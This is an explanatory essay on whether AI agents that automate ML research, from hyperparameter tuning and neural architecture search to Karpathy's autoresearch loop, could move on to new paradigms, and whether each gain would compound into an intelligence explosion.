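# Whether automated AI research can move from tuning models to inventing new paradigms, and what each further gain in intelligence would cost

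## The two questions and the terms they need

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do the work of the people who build them: choosing settings, designing networks, running experiments and deciding what to try next. Language models already do part of this work under human direction. How far they could go alone depends on what kinds of change they can find and whether each improvement makes the next easier or harder.

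A program built to improve a small language model might start by halving the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model, and get a slightly better model. It might next rewrite the attention layer, which lets the model draw on earlier words when it predicts the next one. Then it might propose replacing the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, with a system that learns from the results of its own actions in a simulated world.

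A hyperparameter is a setting that engineers fix before training starts, such as the learning rate, the depth of the network (its number of layers) or the batch size (how many examples the model processes between updates). The architecture is the set of operations a network performs and how they connect, and it includes the attention layer. A paradigm is the general way of building capable models, including what they train on, what signal they learn from and what kind of computation they do. Replacing the transformer with a system that learns by acting changes the paradigm.

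The line between a new architecture and a new paradigm is blurred. Before transformers, engineers built many language models from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one word after another. Transformers learn from the same text and the same learning signal, but they process the words of a passage in parallel during training, so they could count as either. A network that replaces the transformer but still trains on the same text to predict the next word is mostly a change of architecture, however new its parts.

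Agents are language models that repeatedly edit code, run an experiment and read the result. They already tune hyperparameters. The Russian-language news report *ИИ самостоятельно разработал 105 архитектур нейросетей* (2026) describes how one system, ASI-Arch, redesigned layers that use linear attention, a variant that needs less compute than ordinary attention. It is still in doubt whether such programs could propose abandoning the transformer.

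### How a language model learns and gets its score

Engineers train a language model on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that training changes) to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. This stage is called pre-training. Companies usually then train the model further, for instance by rewarding it for solving problems whose answers a program can check.

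The score is calculated on text left out of training. If the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is one bit; at one eighth, it is three bits. The average loss per token is called the cross-entropy loss, and lower is better. Models that cut text into longer tokens have a higher loss per token for the same quality of prediction, so researchers comparing different designs often use validation bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. According to a guide from the software vendor Verdent, this is the total loss divided by the length of the text in bytes, converted to bits. A model with a loss of 3 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and tokens that average four bytes scores about 1.08 bits per byte.

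### Scaling laws and effective compute

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as computation, data or size grows. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. Researchers fit the other five values to the results of many training runs. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and the dataset became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the error from the model being too small, and the third is the error from having too little data. Doubling N shrinks the second term but not the third, so a lab that only enlarges its models gets less improvement per dollar until it also adds data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, so on a fixed budget a larger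 model trains on less data.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that each halving of the remaining error takes a million times as much computation. On a power law, that corresponds to an exponent of about 0.05, so doubling the computation removes about 3.4% of the remaining error.

Effective compute counts both added computation and better algorithms. It is the amount of computation the old methods would have needed to get the same result. If a new recipe needs 1,000 chip-hours to reach a loss that took the old recipe 2,000, the lab has doubled its effective compute without buying more chips. Ho and colleagues added the effect of publication date to the scaling law, fitted it to language models from 2012 to 2023, and found that the computation needed for a given loss halved about every eight months,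 with a 95% confidence interval of around 5 to 14 months.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the loss of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That works out to a halving roughly every nine months.

Both figures measure how much less compute it now takes to reach an old result. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists as one weakness of effective compute that it does not distinguish between reducing the compute needed for an existing capability and reaching a new one. The unit also reduces progress to a single number, although an algorithm may help large models much more than small ones. The GPT-2 figure illustrates the first problem, since the field passed that loss years ago. A search procedure could keep reducing the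 compute needed to reach it without getting closer to anything current models cannot do.

The size of a gain also doesn't depend on how radical the change behind it looks. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The other, known as Chinchilla scaling, was a better balance between model size and training data, which is closer to a new setting than a new design. The exact share is uncertain because the estimate is extrapolated to large amounts of computation. Still, Ho and colleagues separately calculated that the new balance alone cut the computation needed at the frontier of the time by a factor of two to four. An automated system that only found better settings could therefore be quite valuable.

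### Does success at tuning carry over?

The first question is whether success at one rung of this ladder enables a system to reach the next, that is, whether a system that tunes hyperparameters well can go on to design architectures, and whether one that designs architectures can find a new paradigm.

One obstacle is the search space, the set of designs that a search procedure can propose. A tuner that varies learning rate, depth and batch size can never produce a new attention layer, because no combination of those three numbers describes one. Neural architecture search (NAS), the automated search for a good architecture, has a larger space, but in its classical form people still decide which operations the search may combine. An agent that writes code can in principle express any design, so its success depends on which designs it proposes and whether it can recognise a good one.

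Researchers need experiments to recognise a good design, but they can seldom afford to run them at full size. They rely on proxy experiments, which are small, cheap training runs used to predict what would work in a large one. A short run may be enough to test a new learning rate, but a new paradigm might show no advantage until researchers gather different data and pay for a large run. Researchers also cannot use validation bits per byte to score a model that does not predict text.

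Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help research most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing architectures. They argue from first principles, without measurements, but if they are right, a strong record in tuning is weak evidence about how well AI will do at harder kinds of search.

However, proposing a change, testing it and reading the result is much the same activity whether the change is to a number or to a whole design. An agent that learns to interpret failed runs while tuning may be able to use some of that skill when working on new designs. Only experiments can show how much carries over.

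### Does a gain pay for the next one?

The second question, whether one gain in ability is enough to produce the next, goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at all such activities could design even better machines. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

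In a 2025 survey of 25 AI experts, all but two said that automating AI research could lead to such an explosion, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). Good made the much stronger claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and Cunningham and colleagues object to that word in particular. Even for a machine that designs better machines, new ideas may become harder to find, or progress may depend on something the machine cannot speed up, such as computing power or human judgement. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) think the evidence suggests that feedback could outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

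Part of the disagreement comes from people using "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for any process in which AI helps to build better AI, including cases where humans do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI alone speeds up progress while the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay the same. A lab can therefore have recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense and still need more researchers or chips to speed up progress.

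Both questions depend on the difference between a one-off gain and a compounding one. Suppose a training run takes 100 days and an agent finds a change that shortens it by 10%, to 90 days. Later runs with the same recipe also take 90 days, but the lab has made the cut only once, and a shorter run does not by itself show where to find the next one.

Now suppose the change makes the agent a 10% better researcher, so it finds eleven improvements a year instead of ten. Gains compound when an improvement raises the rate at which later improvements arrive. If each round of research makes the agent another 10% better, after three rounds it finds improvements at 1.33 times its original rate.

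Compounding does not guarantee acceleration, though. If each round brings only half the gain of the round before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on), the agent's rate levels off at about 1.21 times its starting value, however many rounds follow. Whether a discovery compounds also depends on what people do with it. A lab that uses the ten saved days for extra experiments gets about 11% more runs from the same chips, which is a modest form of compounding.

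Some gains also have a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level routines that carry out a network's arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel runs at 50% efficiency, further work can at most double its speed. AI that is good mainly at this sort of problem would produce what they call a growth spurt, a burst of faster progress that ends when the easy gains run out.

Researchers use the returns to research, r, to measure how strongly gains compound. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles once. Research input consists of human and AI researchers and the computing power for their experiments. Doubling it makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, and about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5. In the simplest growth equation, where more efficient software is itself the research input, progress speeds up when r is above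 1 and slows down when r is below 1.

The pace in calendar time also depends on the generation time, the time between one improved system and the next one it helps build. Ord gives a range from seconds, for an agent that rewrites the software around a fixed model, through months, for better pre-training, to decades, for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. A steady 10% gain per generation multiplies ability by about 140 in a year if each generation takes a week, and by 1.1 if it takes the whole year.

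### What "human-engineer level" leaves open

Many people expect AI systems that learn from human work to improve until they match human engineers and then stop. "Stopping at human-engineer level" can refer to the quality of the work, its speed or the number of workers, and any of these could level off before the others.

If an AI system could design models only as well as a competent engineer, its owner could still run ten thousand copies of it, each at ten times human speed. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the output, because some of them duplicate each other's work, but the lab would still get through far more research than any human team. Ord points out that several economic models of an "intelligence explosion" describe this case. They track how efficiently AI runs, and efficiency multiplied by computing power gives an amount of labour, so the workforce grows without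 limit in these models. He calls the result a labour explosion.

How much a larger or faster workforce can make up for a limit on quality depends on the task. In hyperparameter tuning, where each trial takes few resources and the results are easy to score, ten thousand ordinary engineers might well find whatever one brilliant engineer would have found. It is much less obvious that they would invent a new paradigm, especially if they are copies of one system and tend to have the same ideas. The term "human-engineer level" is therefore most useful if it refers only to the quality of work that a competent human AI engineer produces, and not to speed or the number of copies. By this definition, a system can stay at human-engineer level for years while research gets faster.

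## Search inside a space that people have defined

Engineers automated parts of model design long before language models could write code. They listed the options, and a program searched for a good combination. The oldest of these programs, which engineers still use, tune hyperparameters.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares several such programs on the same task. Each had 24 hours on one GPU to tune a language model of about 50 million parameters, and each trial was a five-minute training run. The programs could vary 14 settings, including several learning rates, the batch size, the number of layers, and which layers attend to the whole text rather than only to nearby words.

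Random search repeatedly draws every setting at random from its permitted range, trains a model and keeps the best result. Sixty draws have a 95% chance of including at least one from the best 5% of all combinations, however many settings there are. But random search does not use earlier results, and in this experiment 56% of its trials ran out of memory.

Bayesian optimisation uses earlier results to choose the next trial. After each trial it fits a surrogate model, a quick-to-run statistical model that predicts how well untried settings would score and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries settings that the model predicts will score well, or whose scores are uncertain enough to be worth checking. If a learning rate of 0.03 did well while 0.01 and 0.1 did badly, most further trials will fall near 0.03, with an occasional one far away. A variant called TPE (tree-structured Parzen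 estimator) estimates where the good and bad trials lie, then picks settings typical of the good ones.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) samples its trials from a probability distribution over settings. The mean is the combination of settings at the centre of the distribution, the step size is how widely the trials spread, and the covariance matrix records which settings should change together. After each round of trials, the program moves the mean towards the best ones and stretches the distribution in that direction. If large batch sizes do well only with high learning rates, the matrix comes to link the two, and later trials raise both together. The step size grows while the mean keeps moving in the same direction and shrinks when its moves start to cancel out.

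The model's default settings scored about 0.991 validation bits per byte. On average, random search lowered that to 0.9873, CMA-ES to 0.9785 and TPE to 0.9768, so TPE's improvement was nearly four times that of random search. TPE and CMA-ES did better partly because they avoided settings that crash. Only 11% of TPE's trials and 16% of those from CMA-ES ran out of memory.

### Writing an architecture as a list of choices

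The attention pattern in that experiment is already part of the architecture. Any other part of a network can be searched too, once someone defines a set of options for it. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, therefore treat neural architecture search (NAS) as a special case of hyperparameter optimisation.

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) started the modern wave of this work. It represented an image-recognition network as a string of tokens that gave the height, width and number of filters in each layer. Filters are small grids of weights that the network slides across the image. With four options for each of the three settings, a layer has 64 possible forms and a 15-layer network has about 10²⁷, before counting the ways to connect the layers.

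A second, smaller network, the controller, wrote these strings one token at a time. A program then built each network, trained it and measured its accuracy on 5,000 images that it had not trained on. That accuracy determined the reward for the controller, which learned by this rule:

change in controller ∝ (1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁ … aₜ₋₁) × (Rₖ − b)

Here aₜ is the choice at position t, Rₖ is the reward for the k-th network in a batch of m, and b is a running average of earlier rewards. Every choice that went into a network becomes more likely next time if the network's reward is above b, and less likely if it is below. Because the rule does not identify which choice was responsible, the controller needs a large number of trained networks to learn from.

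The image search trained 12,800 networks. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), it used 800 GPUs for two weeks, or about 11,200 GPU-days (one GPU running for one day). On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the best network had an error rate of 3.65%, compared with 3.74% and 3.46% for the best human designs of the time. People also contributed to this result. The controller's own design had an error rate of 4.47%, which fell to 3.65% after Zoph and Le added 40 filters to each layer.

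They also searched for a recurrent cell, the repeated unit of networks such as LSTMs. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, the new cell had a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the previous best model. Perplexity is the number of equally likely words that would leave a model just as uncertain, so lower is better. The improvement is about 0.08 bits per word. Replacing the LSTM cell in Google's translation system with the new cell also improved translation slightly, by 0.5 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

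By 2018, researchers had erased the lead by using better methods to train an ordinary LSTM to a perplexity of 58.8.

### Cheaper searches: evolution and DARTS

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) replaced the controller with evolution. The program searched for two small blocks of operations, called cells, that the network repeats many times. It began with 100 random designs. In each cycle it picked 25 at random, copied the most accurate, made a random change to the copy, and trained it. The change either swapped one operation for another from a fixed list or rewired one connection.

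The program then removes the oldest design, whereas earlier versions removed a poor one. This prevents a network that scored well by luck from staying in the population for the whole run, and it keeps the search from settling too early on a few designs. In a comparison on the same hardware, evolution and reinforcement learning both beat random search and ended at a similar accuracy, but evolution found good networks sooner.

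Each run trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs for about seven days, or roughly 3,150 GPU-days. An enlarged version of the best design, AmoebaNet-A, set a record accuracy of 83.9% on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Real and colleagues describe it as the first evolved image classifier to surpass human designs.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the need to train thousands of separate networks. At each connection in a cell, their method runs all the candidate operations at once and blends the outputs:

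ō(x) = Σₒ wₒ · o(x), where wₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)

Each operation o has an adjustable number α, and the formula turns these numbers into shares that add up to one. If three operations have α values of 2, 1 and 0, their shares of the output are 67%, 24% and 9%. A small change in α makes a small change in the result, so the program can improve the architecture by gradient descent, the same method of gradual adjustment used to train a network's weights.

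The program alternates between adjusting the weights on training data and adjusting α on separate validation data. At the end it keeps the strongest operations and discards the rest. The separation of the data matters. When Liu and colleagues adjusted the weights and α on all the data, one version found cells with an error rate of 4.16% on CIFAR-10, worse than the 3.29% from random search.

With the data kept separate, DARTS reached an error rate of 2.76% after a search that took four GPU-days. The best evolved networks reached 2.55%, and the best from a later reinforcement-learning search, which took 2,000 GPU-days, reached 2.65%. The GPUs were not identical, but DARTS cut the compute needed by a factor of several hundred, with a small loss of accuracy.

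### Where the gains came from

To show that a search method works, researchers have to compare it with chance, using the same search space, training recipe and budget. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes random sampling, which draws a single design, from random search, which draws many and keeps the best. Many NAS papers compared their method with neither, and others gave random search only a few attempts. On Penn Treebank, Liu and colleagues compared DARTS with the best of eight random cells, and DARTS had a much lower perplexity, 55.7 against 59.4.

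Li and Talwalkar gave random search the same two GPU-days as DARTS. By stopping weak candidates early, it evaluated more than 300 cells and reached 56.4. They then added weight sharing, in which one large network contains every option and each candidate uses that network's weights instead of training its own. This improved random search's result to 55.5, slightly better than DARTS.

But when Li and Talwalkar repeated the whole random search with new seeds, it reached only 56.5. The two runs of random search differed from each other by more than random search had differed from DARTS, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better. They also couldn't exactly reproduce any of the 12 NAS papers they checked from leading conferences, because each lacked some of the necessary code, random seeds or documentation.

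Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, investigated which part of the process produced the gains. They ran eight NAS methods on five image datasets and compared each with the average random design from its own search space. Several methods did worse than that average on some datasets. On CIFAR-10, searching added at most 0.69 percentage points, while a better training recipe alone added more than three. With the best recipe, one of eight random designs reached 98.15% accuracy, a quarter of a point below the record.

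Much of the rest was due to the space itself. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space, and all scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. When they replaced the set of operations with a deliberately poor one, the scores shifted by only 0.18 points. People had already fixed the overall plan of the network, and almost any design that fitted the plan worked. In such a space, a design from the best 5% is hardly worse than the best one, so sixty random draws are nearly as good as a clever search.

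Random search does less well where designs differ more. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) tested it on NAS-Bench-101, a collection of architectures with known scores. The best of 2,000 random designs averaged 93.66%, against 94.18% for the best in the collection. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, tested their own method, TuNAS, on three spaces of increasing size, counting only networks that run at about the same speed. These are the accuracies on ImageNet:

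| Designs in the space | TuNAS | Best of 250 random designs | Known good network |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 10²¹ | 76.3% | 75.6% | 76.2% |
| about 10²⁸ | 76.4% | 74.8% | 76.2% |
| about 10⁴³ | 76.6% | 74.9% | 76.5% |

Random search fell further behind in the two larger spaces, although training 250 random designs takes roughly ten times as much compute as one TuNAS run. This is good evidence that the search method itself can contribute something. The last column is just as important, because it shows that the search could match a good human design but hardly improve on it. Bender and colleagues had modelled the largest space on an existing network, MobileNetV3, and the design TuNAS found among the 10⁴³ in that space was 0.1 points better.

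These tests all used image classifiers or small recurrent language models, so they provide little direct evidence about today's systems. They do show that a strong final score is weak evidence that the search method was good, because much of the score was due to the search space and training recipe that people chose.

### Searches closer to today's language models

In 2019 a Google team published the Evolved Transformer, a translation model found by evolutionary search. The search began with the standard transformer instead of random designs, and the result beat the original on four translation benchmarks, according to *AutoTrans* (2020). Its main novelty was a pair of parallel paths, one with attention and one with convolution, which combines each word with its neighbours. *Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* (2020) notes that people had designed the search space specifically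 to combine attention and convolution.

The search that produced the Evolved Transformer cost up to $150,000 and ran on 200 of Google's TPU chips. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) reports that a method related to DARTS found a slightly better network in three of four runs for about $1,250. Google used Evolved Transformer blocks in its 2020 chatbot Meena, but most developers of language models kept the ordinary transformer.

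*Primer* (2021) describes a search aimed at language modelling itself. Most of the gains came from two changes to the transformer. The more effective one squares the output of ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The other adds a short convolution inside the attention layer, so that each position mixes in a little information from its neighbours before the layer compares words. Wider convolutions did not help, and in several cases made the model worse.

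Both changes take only a few lines of code to add to an existing transformer. Nvidia later used squared ReLU in its Nemotron-4 language models, while many other developers preferred a different activation function.

An optimiser is the rule for changing each parameter at each training step. In 2023, Google researchers published one called Lion, which they found by evolving short programs, starting from AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. Lion moves every parameter by the same amount and uses a running average of earlier gradients only to choose the direction. It stores one running average per parameter instead of AdamW's two, which halves the memory needed for them.

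Google used Lion in an advertising system, but it has not generally replaced AdamW. In 2026, Ferreira and colleagues tuned a small language model that trains with AdamW and Muon, both designed by people.

### What the space leaves out

All these searches can return only what their space contains. For example, Zoph and Le searched for a recurrent cell in a space of about 6 × 10¹⁶ cells and tried some 15,000 of them. Every cell in that space read text one word at a time. Zoph and Le had also given each cell the same kind of memory as an LSTM, and the winning cell's first steps looked much like an LSTM's.

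The next year, another team at Google published the transformer, an architecture outside that search space. The field soon abandoned the recurrent cells that the search had been improving.

Giving the search more functions to choose from does not necessarily help. When Zoph and Le added two more mathematical functions, the results were about as good as before. The search could have reached a transformer only if someone had changed the basic plan, in which the model reads one word at a time and updates its memory.

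AutoML-Zero, a 2020 project led by Esteban Real, tested this limit by evolving whole learning algorithms out of basic mathematical operations, such as adding two vectors or multiplying two matrices. Its search space contained no layers, attention or convolution. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from examples. Starting from empty programs, the search arrived at small neural networks that learn by backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each parameter contributed to an error.

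So a search can produce a neural network without anyone listing one as an option. AutoML-Zero could return only what its search space contained, but the space contained so much that this limit is little help in predicting what it could find. However, the search rediscovered methods that people had used for decades, and developers did not adopt it to design large models.

The main obstacle was the amount of computation required, which *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) calls prohibitive. With fifty operations to choose from, there are about 10³⁴ possible twenty-line programs, not counting the choice of which numbers each line works on, and nearly all of them are useless. The searches that produced the Evolved Transformer and Lion were practical partly because they started near something that already worked. AutoML-Zero gave up that advantage to search a wider space.

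People still decided what counted as success. AutoML-Zero scored its programs by how well they learned small classification tasks from labelled examples. Those tasks could not have shown the value of an algorithm that needs a different kind of data or learns from the results of its own actions, even if the operations could express it. Widening the search space from layers to arithmetic therefore made new algorithms possible, but only ones that learn from labelled examples.

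Most later NAS research kept to spaces that people had designed, until language models could write new architectures directly as code. Searching with fewer restrictions still took more computation. When Jeong and colleagues treated every operation in a network as a separate choice, they got up to 10⁹⁰ combinations. They instead had a language model write larger blocks and used a conventional search to combine them.

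## Agents that tune a model by editing its training code

An agent that edits a network's training code can try changes beyond a list of options. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI and later head of AI at Tesla, released a small program that lets an agent do this overnight without supervision.

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) divides the work between three files. The first prepares the data and calculates the score, and neither the user nor the agent changes it. The second contains the whole model, its optimiser and the training loop, all of which the agent may edit. The third contains plain-English instructions, which the user writes and revises.

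The agent edits the training file, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU and measures validation bits per byte. If the score falls, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. If not, it goes back to the previous version and tries something else. It can run about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night.

The time limit makes very different edits comparable, because a larger model gets the same five minutes as a smaller one. An edit that makes each training step slightly less useful can still win if it lets the model get through many more steps. The best design may differ on a faster GPU, so users with different hardware cannot compare their scores.

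The keep-or-discard rule has weaknesses too. If two edits help only together, an agent that tries them one at a time will throw both away. Scores also vary a little between identical runs, so the agent will sometimes keep an edit that did nothing.

### What Karpathy's agent found

The chart Karpathy published at the launch, reprinted in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* (Garry's List), covers 83 runs. The agent kept 15 of the edits, most of which changed settings such as learning rates, batch size and the attention pattern.

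Karpathy then left an agent running for two days. It found 20 improvements in about 700 experiments, according to Kahn (2026) in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*. The agent had worked on a 12-layer network, and Karpathy applied its changes to a 24-layer one.

He measured the effect on a leaderboard that belongs to Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a compact program for building a chatbot from scratch. Contributors compete to match the test results of OpenAI's GPT-2 in the shortest training time on eight GPUs. These were the records up to that point:

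| Date in 2026 | Main change | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Starting recipe | 3.04 |
| 2 February | Less precise arithmetic, which runs faster | 2.91 |
| 5 February | Batches twice as large | 2.76 |
| Early March | Different training text | 2.02 |
| 9 March | The agent's changes | 1.80 |

In nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy attributes every improvement in the last row to a private version of autoresearch. Together they cut training time by 11%, more than either of his February changes did. Much of the reduction came from training on about 8% less text, because the improved recipe reached the same loss sooner.

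According to Karpathy, the agent added a scaling factor that was missing from his attention layer, and applied regularisation, a penalty that keeps parameters small, to one group of parameters that needed it. It widened the short-range attention windows, which he had set too narrow. It also retuned the AdamW optimiser, the schedule for weight decay (another such penalty) and the starting values of the network's weights. The scaling factor was a small repair to the architecture, and nearly everything else was a setting that Karpathy had not yet tuned.

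Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, said that he had got a 19% gain from 37 overnight experiments on his company's data.

Some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automated tuning and architecture search that large labs have used for years. Karpathy answered that the older neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can access the internet. He called it "just engineering" to apply the method to labs' training programs, which are far larger than his 630 lines.

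His reply combines two independent claims, that code offers a larger search space than any list of options and that a language model is better than a statistical tuner at choosing what to try next.

### A test against the older tuners

Ferreira and colleagues compared nine methods on autoresearch. The four classical ones were random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC, a form of Bayesian optimisation that makes its predictions with a collection of decision trees. A program picked the 14 settings out of Karpathy's training file, but people chose the range for each one.

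Four methods relied on a language model. Two were versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model in place of the surrogate in Bayesian optimisation. In the third, an agent used the results so far to propose new values for the 14 settings. In the fourth, Karpathy's approach, the agent rewrote the training file. The ninth method, Centaur, combined CMA-ES with a language model.

The 24-hour limit did not count the time that language models spent thinking, and each method ran three times with different random seeds. Ferreira and colleagues used the open model Qwen3.5 for the main comparison, then repeated the code-editing and Centaur runs with stronger models. The scores are in validation bits per byte, starting from about 0.991:

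| Method | What it can change | Average best score | Standard deviation over three seeds | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | Any training code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
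| SMAC | 14 settings | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen3.5-27B | Any training code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| Code-editing agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any training code | 0.9826 | 0.0004 | 3% |
| LLAMBO, original design | 14 settings | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | 14 settings | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 61% |
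| Agent proposing settings, Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing narrows the gap to the classical methods without closing it, but for Opus 4.6 the claim that a gap remains is too strong. Its measured difference from TPE is 0.0002, about a tenth of the variation between runs of the same method, and three seeds are too few to distinguish the two.

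Even a tie casts some doubt on Karpathy's first claim. All 14 settings are in the training file, so the agent could have made any change that TPE made, and many others, but this extra freedom brought no measurable gain on this task. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether tuning the settings captures most of the improvement possible in five-minute runs or the agent used its freedom poorly.

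The test also left out part of what Karpathy was defending, because his agent can search the internet and use other tools, while the agents in the test received only the current code and a list of past results. Stronger models have also come out since the test. Replacing the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 with the 27-billion-parameter version improved the code-editing score from 0.9910 to 0.9814 (lower is better), and Opus 4.6 improved it again. Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than the larger Qwen, though, so a more capable model does not always tune better.

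### Crashes and poor memory for past trials

Several of the language-model methods kept proposing models too large for the GPU. The original LLAMBO ran out of memory in 48% of its trials, only slightly less often than random search, even though its prompt included every earlier crash. Ferreira and colleagues take this as evidence that small and mid-sized language models struggle to keep track of a search. TPE and CMA-ES update a numerical record after every trial, whereas a language model has to work out the pattern again from a long list of numbers.

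The other LLAMBO result is weaker evidence for this, because the Optuna version doesn't pass failed trials to the part that makes predictions. The problem also seems much smaller when strong models edit code. Only 3 to 5% of trials with Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro crashed.

Ferreira and colleagues argue that avoiding these failures mattered more than trying a wide variety of settings. But a crash took less than 30 seconds, while a full trial took five minutes. Random search still completed about 250 full runs in 24 hours, compared with about 280 for TPE. Crashes therefore wasted little time, and most of TPE's advantage must have come from choosing better settings for the runs that finished.

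The agent that proposed values for the 14 settings had the opposite problem, because it changed them too little. On average, each of its proposals differed from the one before by about a seventh as much as TPE's did. As a result, it almost never crashed. It finished close to the default score and behind random search. The same model did much better when it could edit code.

### Combining the two in Centaur

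In Centaur, CMA-ES proposes the settings for every trial. On about 30% of trials, a language model receives the proposal and the optimiser's mean, step size and covariance matrix. It also receives the five best results and the last 20 trials. It can replace the proposal, and nearly always does. CMA-ES updates on the result either way.

In one such trial, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143 and let every layer attend to the whole text. The language model changed the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit a GPU. CMA-ES works only with numbers and scores, so it had no basis for choosing 64 over 61. The language model also switched every layer to short-range attention, which needs less memory, and raised one of the learning rates. These settings gave the best score so far in that run.

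In that run the language model handled 32% of the trials and produced 25% of the improvements, so its proposals were no more likely to succeed than the optimiser's. It may have helped mainly by keeping unlucky runs from drifting, since the standard deviation between seeds fell from 0.0036 with CMA-ES alone to 0.0005 with Centaur and the larger Qwen.

Too much help made things worse. When the larger Qwen handled 80% of the trials, the score was 0.9902, hardly better than the default.

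Centaur with Opus 4.6 had the best average in the experiment, 0.0029 better than TPE. This difference is more convincing than the one between TPE and the code-editing agent, though it also depends on three runs each. It is less clear that Opus was responsible, because Centaur did almost as well with the tiny Qwen handling only 10% of the trials, reaching 0.9744 in two runs.

A hybrid that varied only 14 numbers beat an agent that could rewrite the program. Ferreira and colleagues suggest next pairing CMA-ES with a code-editing agent, which could add new options for CMA-ES to tune.

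### Do agents gain from architecture or from settings?

Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, appears to contradict this account. Li analysed 10,469 experiments in which two agents, running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, built systems to detect collisions in dashcam video. Li concludes that the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in performance and hyperparameters only 6%.

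The agents in this study mostly filled in a form, choosing among six pretrained vision networks, five ways of combining video frames and a few options for the rest, which gave 108,000 combinations before the continuous settings. They did not write new architectures. This is much closer to the older searches than to autoresearch, so the study's design does not support using that figure here.

"Architecture" in this study also mostly means which pretrained network the agents picked. Those networks differ in training data as well as structure. The way of combining frames explained only 3.5% of the variation among experiments that used the best network, which was trained on video. When Li compared equal numbers of experiments from each group, the share explained by architecture as a whole fell from 94% to 50%.

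Even if calculated correctly, the share of variation in scores explained by the choice of network doesn't measure how much of an agent's later progress came from changing networks. Suppose an agent tries a hopeless network fifty times and a good one fifty times. The choice of network will explain nearly all the variation in the scores, even if the agent picked the good network on the first day and made all its later progress by tuning.

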